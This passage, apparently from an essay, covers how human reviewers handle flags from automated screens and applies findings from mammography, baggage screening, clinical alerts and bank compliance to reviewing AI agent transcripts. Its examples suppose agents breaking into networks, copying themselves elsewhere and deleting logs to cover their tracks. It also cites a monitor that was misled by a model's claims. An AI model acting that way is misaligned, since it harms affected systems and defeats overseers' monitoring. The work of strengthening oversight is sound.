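The cases were hard. Six senior readers reviewed the cancers, and from their comments the researchers judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. With those six excluded, readers who saw the marks found 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers who didn't see the marks found 54%, so a large gap remained. The two groups were different people and were not randomly assigned, which weakens the comparison.

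The readers had good reason to rely on the software, because all 20 had used it in an earlier trial where it left only one or two cancers unmarked in each set of 60 cases. In the new set it left nine unmarked. The researchers didn't tell the readers, who don't seem to have noticed. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four believed the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

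A software update could produce the same mismatch in a real clinic. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance.

Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed cancers. Readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Eye-tracking in the British experiment gives some support to the first explanation. On the cancers that the software missed, readers' eyes settled on the image 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without the software. That difference is tiny compared with the drop in sensitivity, which almost halved, so readers probably saw many of these cancers and dismissed them. Telling readers to look harder would not fix that.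 In the 2004 experiment, the researchers had told readers to study the films in the normal way before looking at the software's marks.

The software can still be worth using. Suppose it misses ten cancers in every 100, and the absence of a mark lowers readers' sensitivity on those ten from 71% to 39%. The readers then lose about three cancers they would have found alone, and better detection of the other 90 can easily make up for that. In MASAI, the Swedish trial, the women whose scans went through the software did at least as well as the others. Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* describes a smaller experiment in which 12 radiologists read 150 examinations more accurately with AI support than without it. But averages hide the loss on cases the software misses. The earlier trial behind Alberdi's work had found no significant effect of the marks on readers' overall sensitivity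 or specificity, and the problem appeared only in a separate analysis of the software's misses.

### Looking in the wrong part of a flagged case

The middle row of Alberdi's table is the most relevant to transcripts. In those 11 cases, the software marked the wrong place on the mammogram, and readers who saw the marks found fewer of the cancers. A screening tool can make the same mistake with a transcript, highlighting a harmless command on page 3 when the real break-in is on page 40. The reviewer checks page 3, finds nothing wrong and dismisses the flag.

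People often miss what they are not looking for. Shin describes an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for lung nodules failed to report a matchbox-sized picture of a gorilla, though many had looked straight at it. In another, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning in an eye when asked whether the patient had a melanoma.

AI models behave in a similar way, which matters if a model summarises flagged cases for the reviewer. Shin gave four models 64 invented radiology cases, each pairing a lung nodule with something more urgent, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models mentioned the urgent finding in only 8% to 53% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, but almost every time when asked to report all significant findings. In a small follow-up test, a separate model with open-ended instructions caught every omitted finding.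 The cases were artificial, other models scored the answers, and two of the four models were old. Even so, a developer who asks a model whether an agent did what the flag says should expect it to answer only that question and not to mention other problems.

### Missing what is rare

Reviewers also miss bad cases because they rarely see them. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*, and it occurs even without screening software. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered images of overlapping objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, people also gave up sooner on images without one.

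Some of those misses were due to haste, since people who get a chance to correct their last answer often catch the mistake. This raises the question of whether the tendency to miss rare targets persists outside the laboratory. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) had professional screeners check five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. Weapons were rare in every set but the fourth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners were better at finding weapons in that set, and that the improvement carried over into the last set, when weapons were rare again.

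*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a HealthManagement.org article, describes the most realistic test. Over nine months, researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half were cancers, they missed fewer.

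Even when targets are fairly common overall, reviewers can miss a particular kind that is rare. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a transcript reviewer who regularly sees agents edit the wrong file may become very good at spotting that mistake and still miss the one agent that copies itself to another machine.

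Triage helps with this as well as saving time, because removing most of the harmless cases makes bad ones less rare for the person who reads the rest. Jeremy Wolfe, who led the tool and airport experiments, doubts that the gain is large in breast screening, where triaging away half of the cases would only raise the prevalence of cancer from about 0.4% to 0.8% (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). The assumed transcript screen raises the share of bad transcripts much more, from 0.1% to 4.3%, but that is still low. Untrained people searching for targets that appear in 10% of cases or fewer can miss 40% or more of them, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

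### How much evidence to demand

Demanding more evidence for something rare is often correct, so not all of this is carelessness. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later adopted, gives a precise account of this. Harmless and bad cases overlap in how suspicious they look, so no reviewer can separate them perfectly. The reviewer has to choose a *criterion*, the strength of evidence at which they will uphold a flag. A stricter criterion produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

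The lowest total cost comes from upholding a flag when

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{bad})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{harmless})} > \frac{\text{harmless cases}}{\text{bad cases}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

The left side is how many times more often the evidence appears in bad cases than in harmless ones. In the assumed queue, the odds that a case is harmless rather than bad are 1,998 to 90, or about 22 to 1. A reviewer who considers both errors equally serious should therefore uphold a flag only if the evidence is at least 22 times as common in bad cases as in harmless ones.

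Suppose a reviewer sees that an agent opened a file of passwords, and suppose bad transcripts contain this ten times as often as harmless ones. This lowers the odds that the transcript is harmless from 22 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1, so it is still more likely to be harmless, even though the evidence sounds damning. If a miss is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should uphold the flag anyway.

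The 22 to 1 odds already account for the flag. Before the screen ran, the odds were 999 to 1. The flag brought them down to 22 to 1 because it is 45 times as common among bad transcripts as among good ones. A reviewer who finds weak evidence and then thinks "but the screen flagged it too" counts the flag twice. This double counting is harder to spot when the reviewer notices only what the screen had already detected, such as an alarming keyword.

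To see how much the cost of a miss matters, assume also that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, with the bad transcripts' average two standard deviations above the harmless ones'. (This is about how well Dixon's students with the alert prone to false alarms could tell failures from normal readings.) The best criterion then gives these results:

| Assumed cost of a miss, in false alarms | Evidence ratio needed | Bad transcripts upheld, of 90 | Harmless transcripts upheld, of 1,998 |
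|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 26 | 11 |
| 22.2 | 1 | 76 | 317 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 86 | 804 |

In this table, a reviewer with the same skill catches 26 bad transcripts or 86, depending on how heavily the reviewer weighs a miss against a false alarm. The 72 catches assumed earlier would fit a reviewer who treats a miss as about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. If a developer never tells its reviewers how to weigh the two errors, they have to decide for themselves.

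Experiments suggest that people adopt a stricter criterion for reporting targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews work in which lower prevalence reduced both hits and false alarms, as a stricter criterion would. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection of rare targets. It also raised false alarms, which again suggests a shift in criterion.

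However, the theory assumes that the reviewer has looked at the evidence, and the same review reports that people look at fewer objects as targets get rarer. A reviewer who stops at page 8 of a 40-page transcript will miss evidence on page 30 because they never read it, not because their criterion is too strict. Weighing misses more heavily will help that reviewer only if it also keeps them reading.

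### When dismissing flags suits the reviewer

The first row of the table shows that careful review gains little if all errors count the same. A reviewer who reads all 2,088 flagged transcripts and applies the best criterion makes 75 mistakes (64 misses and 11 false alarms), while one who dismisses every flag unread makes 90. People can't be expected to read thousands of long transcripts to avoid 15 mistakes.

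If the developer considers a miss as harmful as 100 false alarms, dismissing every flagged case does as much harm as 9,000 false alarms, while using the best criterion does as much as about 1,200. Dismissing every case barely lowers the reviewer's accuracy score, but it loses nearly all of the benefit of screening.

Reviewers' own incentives also usually push them towards dismissing flags. A reviewer who upholds a flag has to write it up and perhaps annoy the colleague whose test triggered it, and if the flag turns out to be wrong, everyone knows who upheld it. A wrong dismissal hurts somebody else, later (as with Anthropic's faulty training environments), and may never be discovered. Reviewers are even more inclined to dismiss flags when the queue is too long to read.

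The same habit can also lead people to approve things too readily, because they drift towards whichever answer is usually right. People who use AI coding agents are often asked to approve the agent's next step, and most of the steps are fine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. It is a position paper that argues from other people's research, but the mechanism is the one the baggage experiments measured.

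Raising the stakes of a miss helps reviewers catch rare bad cases, but it will not fully offset the effect of going a week without seeing one. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward than common ones. Prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward.

### Staff who overrode wrong scores

The strongest evidence that people can resist a faulty tool comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to open an investigation. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs because of a technical fault, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low without knowing they were wrong.

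*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed when the county introduced the tool, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

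The study examined real decisions about families rather than volunteers' decisions in a test session. The scoring errors were accidental, so the researchers couldn't choose which scores were wrong or by how much. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, but they may still have followed many of them. The finding still contradicts the idea that people always follow the score.

These staff's most important advantage was probably that they had evidence the tool lacked. The tool calculated its score from the county's records, while the staff had also heard what the caller said. If a family got a low score and the caller had just described a badly injured child, the conflict was obvious. The radiologists in the experiments had only the same image as the software, so the software's result could determine how they read an ambiguous shadow.

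The hotline staff had two other advantages. They had practice deciding without the tool, because their job existed before it did, and they opened investigations on a large share of calls, so neither answer was common enough to become automatic. The Dratsch experiment, by contrast, began with ten correct suggestions in a row, and Alberdi's readers had learned to trust the software in an earlier trial where it performed much better. Authority alone can't explain the difference, because the radiologists could disagree with the software without a supervisor's permission.

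A transcript reviewer who reads only the agent's account of what it did has the same evidence as the screening tool and can be misled in the same way, as Anthropic's monitor was by a model's description of its surroundings as simulated. A reviewer who can also check the network logs or the files the agent changed has evidence beyond that account, much as hotline staff do when they hear the caller's voice.

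## Setting the threshold and the size of the queue

Checking network logs and changed files takes time, and reviewers with a long queue may not have it. In the invented example, the screen flags 2,088 transcripts. If each one takes 10 minutes to review, the whole queue needs 348 hours, and the team has 150. (These numbers are assumed too, and 10 minutes is quick for a transcript that may be dozens of pages long.)

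The team can therefore review only 900 of the flags properly. The developer could let reviewers pick 900 at random, hurry them through all 2,088, or raise the threshold so that the screen flags fewer transcripts.

### Three ways to spend 150 hours

As before, we assume that reviewers recognise 80% of the bad transcripts they open if they spend 10 minutes on each. We also assume that this falls to 55% at four minutes each, and that a higher threshold would give the screen a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 99.3%. The last row of the table shows what the team could do with enough time.

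| Assumed numbers | Flags read | Hours | Bad transcripts not flagged | Flagged but not caught | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read 900 flags at random | 900 | 150 | 10 | 59 | 31 |
| Read every flag in 4 minutes | 2,088 | 139 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Raise the threshold | 774 | 129 | 25 | 15 | 60 |
| Read every flag in 10 minutes | 2,088 | 348 | 10 | 18 | 72 |

Reading at random does worst because reviewers never open 51 of the 90 bad transcripts in the queue. Raising the threshold does best within the 150 hours, but that depends on how much less accurate reviewers are when they hurry. If they could recognise more than two-thirds of the bad transcripts at four minutes each, reading everything quickly would be better. If they recognised only about a third, hurrying would be no better than reading 900 at random. The developer can measure this accuracy by timing reviewers on transcripts whose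 correct labels it already knows.

Raising the threshold also increases the number of bad transcripts the screen misses from 10 to 25. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flag, it stays on file, so somebody can reopen the case. But the 15 bad transcripts that lose their flags would join 99,211 others that nobody has a particular reason to open.

### Reading in order of score

The developer can avoid much of this problem by keeping the old threshold and having reviewers start with the highest scores. The 774 transcripts that would pass the higher threshold are the top of the existing queue. Reviewers would finish them in 129 hours and could use the other 21 hours to read 126 more, which would bring the expected catch to about 61. The remaining 1,188 transcripts keep their flags, and reviewers can return to them if they get more time.

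Reading cases in this order helps only if higher-scoring cases are more likely to be bad. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) tested this with software that looked for possible medical errors. The software scored each decision about a heart surgery patient, such as ordering a drug, by how unusual the decision was for patients in a similar condition. Fifteen experts in critical care judged 222 of the resulting alerts. The share they considered correct ranged from 25% to 66% and was highest for the most unusual decisions.

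If the screen consistently gives low scores to some kind of bad behaviour, reviewers working in score order will never reach it. They could spend the spare 21 hours on a random selection of the lower-scoring flags instead of the next 126 in order. This would probably reduce the number of catches by less than one.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The screen's accuracy doesn't help the developer choose a threshold. Raising the threshold in the example increases accuracy from 98% to 99.3%, even though the screen misses 15 more bad transcripts. The developer needs to compare the effort of reading one more flagged transcript with the harm that reading it might prevent.

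Let $q$ be the chance that a case with a given score is bad, $r$ the share of bad cases that reviewers recognise, $B$ the harm that catching one prevents, and $c$ the cost of reading a case, including the occasional harmless one that reviewers uphold by mistake. Flagging the case is worthwhile if

$$q\,r\,B > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q > \frac{c}{r\,B}$$

The threshold should be at the score where the two sides are equal.

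In the assumed queue, reviewers need about two hours of reading for each bad transcript they catch among the top 774 flags. The other 1,314 flags include only 15 bad transcripts, about one in 88. Reading them all would take 219 hours and catch 12, or about 18 hours per catch. If the developer would gladly spend more than 18 hours of a reviewer's time to catch one more bad transcript, it should keep the lower threshold and find the missing 198 hours. (The 18 hours is an average, and flags near the bottom of the queue will cost more per catch.)

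The hours reviewers have available determine how far down the queue they get each week, but whether that is far enough depends on how serious a missed case would be. A developer that considers only the hours will never find out if its team is too small.

### A bank that capped its alerts

*Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), by FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that fights money laundering, describes how U.S. Bank based the number of alerts it investigated on its staffing. From at least 2009 until 2014, the bank set its monitoring software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. It had about 30 investigators, and an employee's notes describe the number of alerts they worked on as "based solely on staffing levels".

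The bank's staff examined samples of transactions just below the cut-off, and over one year an average of 50% of these led to a suspicious activity report, which banks must send to the government. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012.

A suspicious activity report records a suspicion, not a proven crime, so 50% isn't quite the precision of those alerts. Still, investigators would have found something to report in half the cases just below the cut-off, a far higher yield than in the transcript example, where about one in 88 flags below the higher threshold is bad. Limiting the queue to what reviewers can handle is reasonable when few of the excluded cases are bad or when the harm is small, but U.S. Bank had evidence that neither condition held.

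A later review of part of the period led the bank to file 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity that its caps had hidden. FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty. It also penalised a bank official who had been told by two subordinates that the caps made the monitoring inadequate.

For some kinds of case, the law leaves little room to accept more misses to save reading time. NYDFS, New York State's financial regulator, describes one in its *Consent Order* (2025) with Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App. With data from one of its suppliers, Block's system raised no alert on a Bitcoin transfer unless the recipient's wallet had more than 1% exposure to wallets connected with terrorism. Sending any amount to such wallets is illegal, and NYDFS objected that Block had no risk analysis to justify a threshold above zero.

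According to NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2023) with the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, New York also requires financial firms to document their thresholds and the assumptions behind them, and to keep checking that they still make sense. AI developers would benefit from doing the same, because someone who inherits an unexplained threshold can't tell whether it was based on how much harm a missed case would do or on how many people were on the team that year.

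### What too many flags do to reviewers

The calculations so far assume that reviewers take each flag as seriously in a long queue as in a short one. They therefore leave out *alert fatigue*, the tendency to ignore alerts after getting too many of them, especially useless ones.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so if half of the alarms were true, they responded to about half. Matching works badly for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones, because a person who responds to a random three-quarters of the alarms will ignore a quarter of the real emergencies.

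Only 4.3% of the assumed screen's flags are correct, a far lower rate than for any alarm in that experiment. If reviewers took 4.3% of the 2,088 flags seriously and picked them at random, they would pick about 90, of which only about four would be bad. Reviewers should do much better if they open the transcripts, because they will then have evidence to go on.

The most detailed evidence from real work comes from clinics in and around New York City. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.6 million alerts that 112 clinicians received over three and a half years. Most were reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccination that was due, and the rest were warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. Clinicians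 accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

Clinicians who averaged one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. If the extra reminders caused that drop, adding a fourth reminder to a visit that already had three would reduce the total accepted, because four reminders at 70% of the old acceptance rate produce fewer acceptances than three at the full rate. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five percentage points more of the reminders that were repeats.

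The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so being busy doesn't explain the pattern. Ancker and colleagues also looked for signs that clinicians grow numb to an alert over time. Only six new reminders had enough data, and just one, for flu vaccinations, showed an early peak and then a decline. Many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But the researchers cite a trial in which responses to a different kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so numbness may still be a problem in some settings.

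The study was observational, and nobody checked which of the dismissals were mistakes. Many were probably correct, since clinicians know things about their patients that aren't in the software. Clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit well with a simple explanation based on overload.

Newer research mostly finds that heavy alerting causes problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from devices that patients wear. Thirty found mainly negative effects, 14 positive effects and four a mixture. In some cases, staff deliberately switched alarms off.

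Clinical alerts are a problem partly because they interrupt other work. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for some other purpose. Interruption is less of a problem for transcript reviewers because they sit down to review flags, but they still face useless and repeated ones.

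### Tiers, duplicates and daily limits

A score usually measures how likely a case is to be bad, not how much harm it would do. Suppose one flag has a 2% chance of being a break-in and another has a 20% chance of being an edit to the wrong file. Reviewers should open the possible break-in first if a break-in would do more than ten times as much harm as the edit.

Severity tiers are a simple way to do this. The developer groups flags by what the model may have done and gives each group a deadline, and reviewers read each group in order of score. Someone might read every flag for a possible break-in the day it comes in, while flags for edits to the wrong file wait until there is time. The threshold can also be lower for more severe groups, because missing a case there does more harm, which makes it worth reading flags that are less likely to be right.

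Putting a type of case in the wrong risk tier affects every case of that type. The payments company Block rated transactions with exposure to "mixers", services that hide where cryptocurrency came from, as medium risk, but the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) concluded that they should have been rated high risk. Tiers also stop being useful if cautious managers put almost every case in the top one.

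The evidence for these remedies is thin. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, reports that single-site studies have found it feasible to use severity tiers, to require clinicians to justify overriding a severe alert, and to use software that learns which alerts a clinician ignores and suppresses them. Suppressing ignored alerts seems risky for any screen meant to catch rare harm, since the software would also learn from the clinician's mistakes.

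Merging duplicate flags is safer and can save a lot of time. Suppose the badly worded test described earlier accounts for 400 of the harmless flags. Reading them separately would take about 67 hours. If the developer groups them, a reviewer could read 20 in just over three hours, though the other 380 could include a bad transcript. Merging also avoids asking reviewers for the same decision repeatedly. After clinicians in Ancker's study had overridden a reminder once, they overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient that year.

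But merging flags should never delete the later ones. U.S. Bank had a rule that blocked new alerts on an account for 90 days after it triggered one, however suspicious its activity became. According to FinCEN, a limited review of three of the bank's detection rules estimated that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. Five flags on one account in a month may be more alarming than one, so the reviewer should see the count. A new kind of behaviour or a much higher score should reopen the case.

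A daily limit on flags per reviewer can protect the quality of review. At 10 minutes per flag, a reviewer can read 36 flags in six hours, and the team's 150 hours come to 25 such days of work. It is hard to say whether 36 is too many. The July 2026 review cites a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported being less vigilant than those who got fewer than 10, and overrode more alerts. But the study relied partly on the nurses' own reports, and responding to an alert in the middle of a ward round is very different from reading a transcript. A developer would do better to check whether its own reviewers miss more towards the end of the day.

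The daily limit should apply only to the flags a person reads, and the screen should still record every flag. If 50 flags arrive and the reviewer reads 36, the other 14 should remain visible as unread. U.S. Bank's caps prevented the extra alerts from appearing, so the queue never looked too long.

### When the backlog grows

Suppose the example repeats every week, with 100,000 new transcripts and 150 hours of review. At the original threshold, the backlog grows by 1,188 flags a week. After ten weeks it contains 11,880 flags, more than 13 weeks of work. If the developer then raises the threshold for new transcripts, 774 flags arrive each week and the team has time to review 126 old ones, so clearing the backlog would take about 94 weeks.

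Block's backlog of alerts grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020, according to NYDFS. The company had not foreseen how many alerts its growing customer base and new monitoring tools would produce. Its procedures gave analysts 60 days to review an alert and recommend whether to report it. NYDFS examined reports from February 2021 to September 2022 and found that Block took an average of 70 days to start investigating a case and 129 days to file the report. Suspicious customers could keep using the service in the meantime.

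Because a backlog is slow to clear, the developer should decide in advance what will trigger action and who can order it. The age of the oldest unread flag in the top tier is a better trigger than the total number of flags, since leaving a thousand flags about misplaced edits unread may do less harm than missing one about a break-in.

Hiring reviewers in a rush to clear a backlog can lead to poor reviews. By the end of 2021, Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts. It hired over 1,000 contractors, and in April 2022 it told NYDFS that the backlog was gone. An audit firm then sampled the work of three contractors who had cleared about 73,000 of the alerts. More than half of the sampled alerts failed the quality check. In a sample of 186 alerts of one kind, one contractor's failure rate was 96%.

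Coinbase already suspected these three contractors of poor work, so the rest may have done better. Even so, the company decided to review about 52,000 alerts again. Its training had been unsuitable for so many people, it had not properly tracked attendance, and at first it had no system for auditing the contractors' quality control. Clearing a backlog this way is worse than leaving it alone, because the bad cases now have a record showing that somebody checked them.

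Slowing the intake gives a company time to train people properly. Coinbase's monthly transactions had grown 25-fold in less than two years, and a company in that position could limit new accounts until its reviewers catch up. In the assumed example, the developer could run fewer tests, since the team could keep up with only about 43,000 transcripts a week at the original threshold. Raising the threshold would also shrink the backlog, but some of the bad transcripts would then go unread.

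Even a short wait for review can be too long when the flagged harm is serious. An agent that breaks into one network on Monday can break into several more before a reviewer opens the flag on Friday. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways that systems of AI agents can fail. If reviewers can't keep up with flags for harm that serious, the developer should stop the activity that produces them, as Anthropic did when it froze changes to its training environments.

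A hospital can't stop scanning patients while reviewers clear a backlog, and a welfare office can't stop paying claims. If the office holds every flagged claim until someone reviews it, most of the harm from the delay may fall on families who did nothing wrong. It could instead pay any claim still unreviewed after a deadline and continue the review, though it would sometimes have to recover money from people who were not entitled to it.

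## What the reviewer is shown, and in what order

In the invented example, a reviewer has ten minutes for each flagged transcript, which may be dozens of pages long. What the review software shows first matters a great deal. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, which Mitchell and colleagues call *anchoring*. A reviewer who starts with a high score and a highlighted passage may never assess the case independently.

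### Judging before seeing the tool's answer

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the tool's output. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool showed a confidence score for each finding and put a red triangle next to those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output with the image. The other eight recorded their diagnoses, then saw the output and could change their answers.

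Radiologists who saw the output immediately reported 71% of the findings the tool had flagged, compared with 65% for those who judged first. The triangle seems to have swayed the first group more than the number did. That group reported 20% of the findings that scored just below the 60% cut-off and 48% of those just above it, although the tool was almost equally confident about both. Radiologists who judged first reported 25% and 40%. They hardly changed their answers after seeing the triangles, so the findings themselves must explain part, but not all, of the first group's jump from 20% to 48%.

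Judging first made the radiologists less likely to copy the tool's mistakes. On findings that experts usually agree about, they were right 66% of the time when the tool was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its output immediately. When the tool was right, they did slightly worse (94% against 96%). The tool was right about 94% of all findings, so the two effects nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy was 90% for those who judged first and 91% for the others. These differences are small for an experiment with 19 people. The balance could differ for the assumed transcript screen, because about 22 of every 23 transcripts it flags are harmless.

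The radiologists who judged first didn't take noticeably longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though individuals varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real delay. But those who judged first rated the tool lower for speeding them up (2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group) and found it useful for fewer of the images (17%, compared with 36%).

A more serious drawback is that the reviewers mostly ignored the tool once they had made up their minds. They changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and when they disagreed with the tool, they deferred to it about 5% of the time. The tool was more accurate than they were, so they should probably have followed it more often. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion about a finding that the tool had not flagged. Although asking for a first judgment protects reviewers from wrong flags, it can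 also keep them from making use of correct ones.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found a larger benefit among people with no special training. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and was right for 75% of the meals. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

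| When the AI chose the wrong ingredient | Chose the right one | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Decide first, wait, or click | 27% | 48% |

The obstacles helped, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The three obstacles did not differ significantly, so an enforced pause may work about as well as a recorded judgment, but a recorded judgment also lets the developer see later whether the tool changed the reviewer's mind. Over all the meals, including those where the AI was right, people did equally well with and without the obstacles.

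People rated the designs with obstacles as more complex. Those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. A manager who chooses review software by asking reviewers which version they prefer may therefore pick the one that misleads them most.

### A queue that gives the answer away

In both experiments, people could make a first judgment without knowing what the tool had concluded. That is harder with a queue of flagged cases, because the reviewer knows before opening a transcript that the screen flagged it. The radiologists had no such clue, because the tool had flagged only 11% of the possible findings.

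The developer can hide the score, the reason for the flag and the highlighted passage until the reviewer has made a first judgment. The reviewer then knows that something triggered the screen, but not what or where, and has to read the whole transcript to find out.

To hide the flag itself, the developer would have to mix unflagged transcripts into the queue. Matching every flagged transcript in the example with an unflagged one would add 2,088 transcripts and 348 hours of reading. On average, the added transcripts would contain 0.2 bad ones. The share of bad transcripts in the queue would fall from 4.3% to 2.2%, and reviewers miss more when bad cases are rarer.

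The team does have time to add a smaller number. If it reads the 774 highest-scoring flags and 86 unflagged transcripts chosen at random, it can finish all 860 in 143 of its 150 hours. Reading 86 more flags instead would find at most about one more bad transcript. Reviewers would still know that nine out of ten transcripts in the queue were flagged, so they could guess that any given one probably was. But they could no longer assume that every transcript contains something suspicious, and the developer would also learn a little from the 86 about what the screen misses.

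Neither experiment tested mixed queues, so the case for them is inferred from the results above. The developer should tell reviewers that the queue is mixed, or they may feel tricked when they find out. Before a reviewer makes a final decision, the developer should also reveal whether the transcript was flagged. In the example, a flagged transcript is about 420 times as likely to be bad as an unflagged one, which is too much information to withhold permanently.

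Mixing unflagged cases into the review queue requires more care when the cases concern people. A welfare office that does this subjects families to scrutiny that nothing in their claims prompted, so it should at least keep paying them during the review.

### Scores and reasons

After the reviewer has made a first judgment, the software can show the screening tool's score, the reason for the flag, the evidence behind it, or all three.

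A reviewer who can see why a transcript was flagged should be able to tell when the reasoning is bad. Gaube and colleagues suggest that effective oversight may require explanations and stated uncertainty.

Many earlier experiments that seemed to show explanations help people make better decisions used AI systems far more accurate than the people they advised. In one, people working alone could tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI. With the AI's help, people reached 75%. Anything that persuaded them to agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, and letting the AI decide alone would have been more accurate still.

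In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, though many didn't pass the screening test. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words in the review that had most influenced the AI.

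On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time unaided and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. When they also saw an explanation of the recommendation, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the book reviews or the logic questions either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This did not happen on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there.

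For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, including an argument for every wrong answer the AI might recommend. A language model, or a person with a little skill, can write a plausible argument for almost any answer. So a reviewer who asks only whether the reason for a flag sounds sensible will learn little about whether the flag is correct.

Doubting a recommendation only helps people who can work out the right answer. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing arguments for two answers when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate.

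A score is less persuasive than an argument, but it is easy to misread. A score of 0.91 may look like a 91% chance that the transcript is bad, when it might only mean that the transcript ranks above most others. Fogliato and colleagues had to warn their radiologists that the tool's confidence might not be a true probability. The developer can avoid this by showing the results of past reviews instead. In the assumed example, 75 of the 774 highest-scoring flags are bad, so the software could display "about 1 in 10 flags with scores like this were bad". For the remaining flags, the figure would be about 1 in 88. These figures count only the bad transcripts that reviewers recognised, so in practice they will be somewhat too low.

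Evidence differs from a reason because the reviewer can check it. If the reason for a flag is "The agent tried to cover its tracks", the evidence could be the command that deleted a log file, with its page number. The reviewer can look at what came before the command and decide whether the agent was covering its tracks or clearing disk space.

### AI help with finding the evidence

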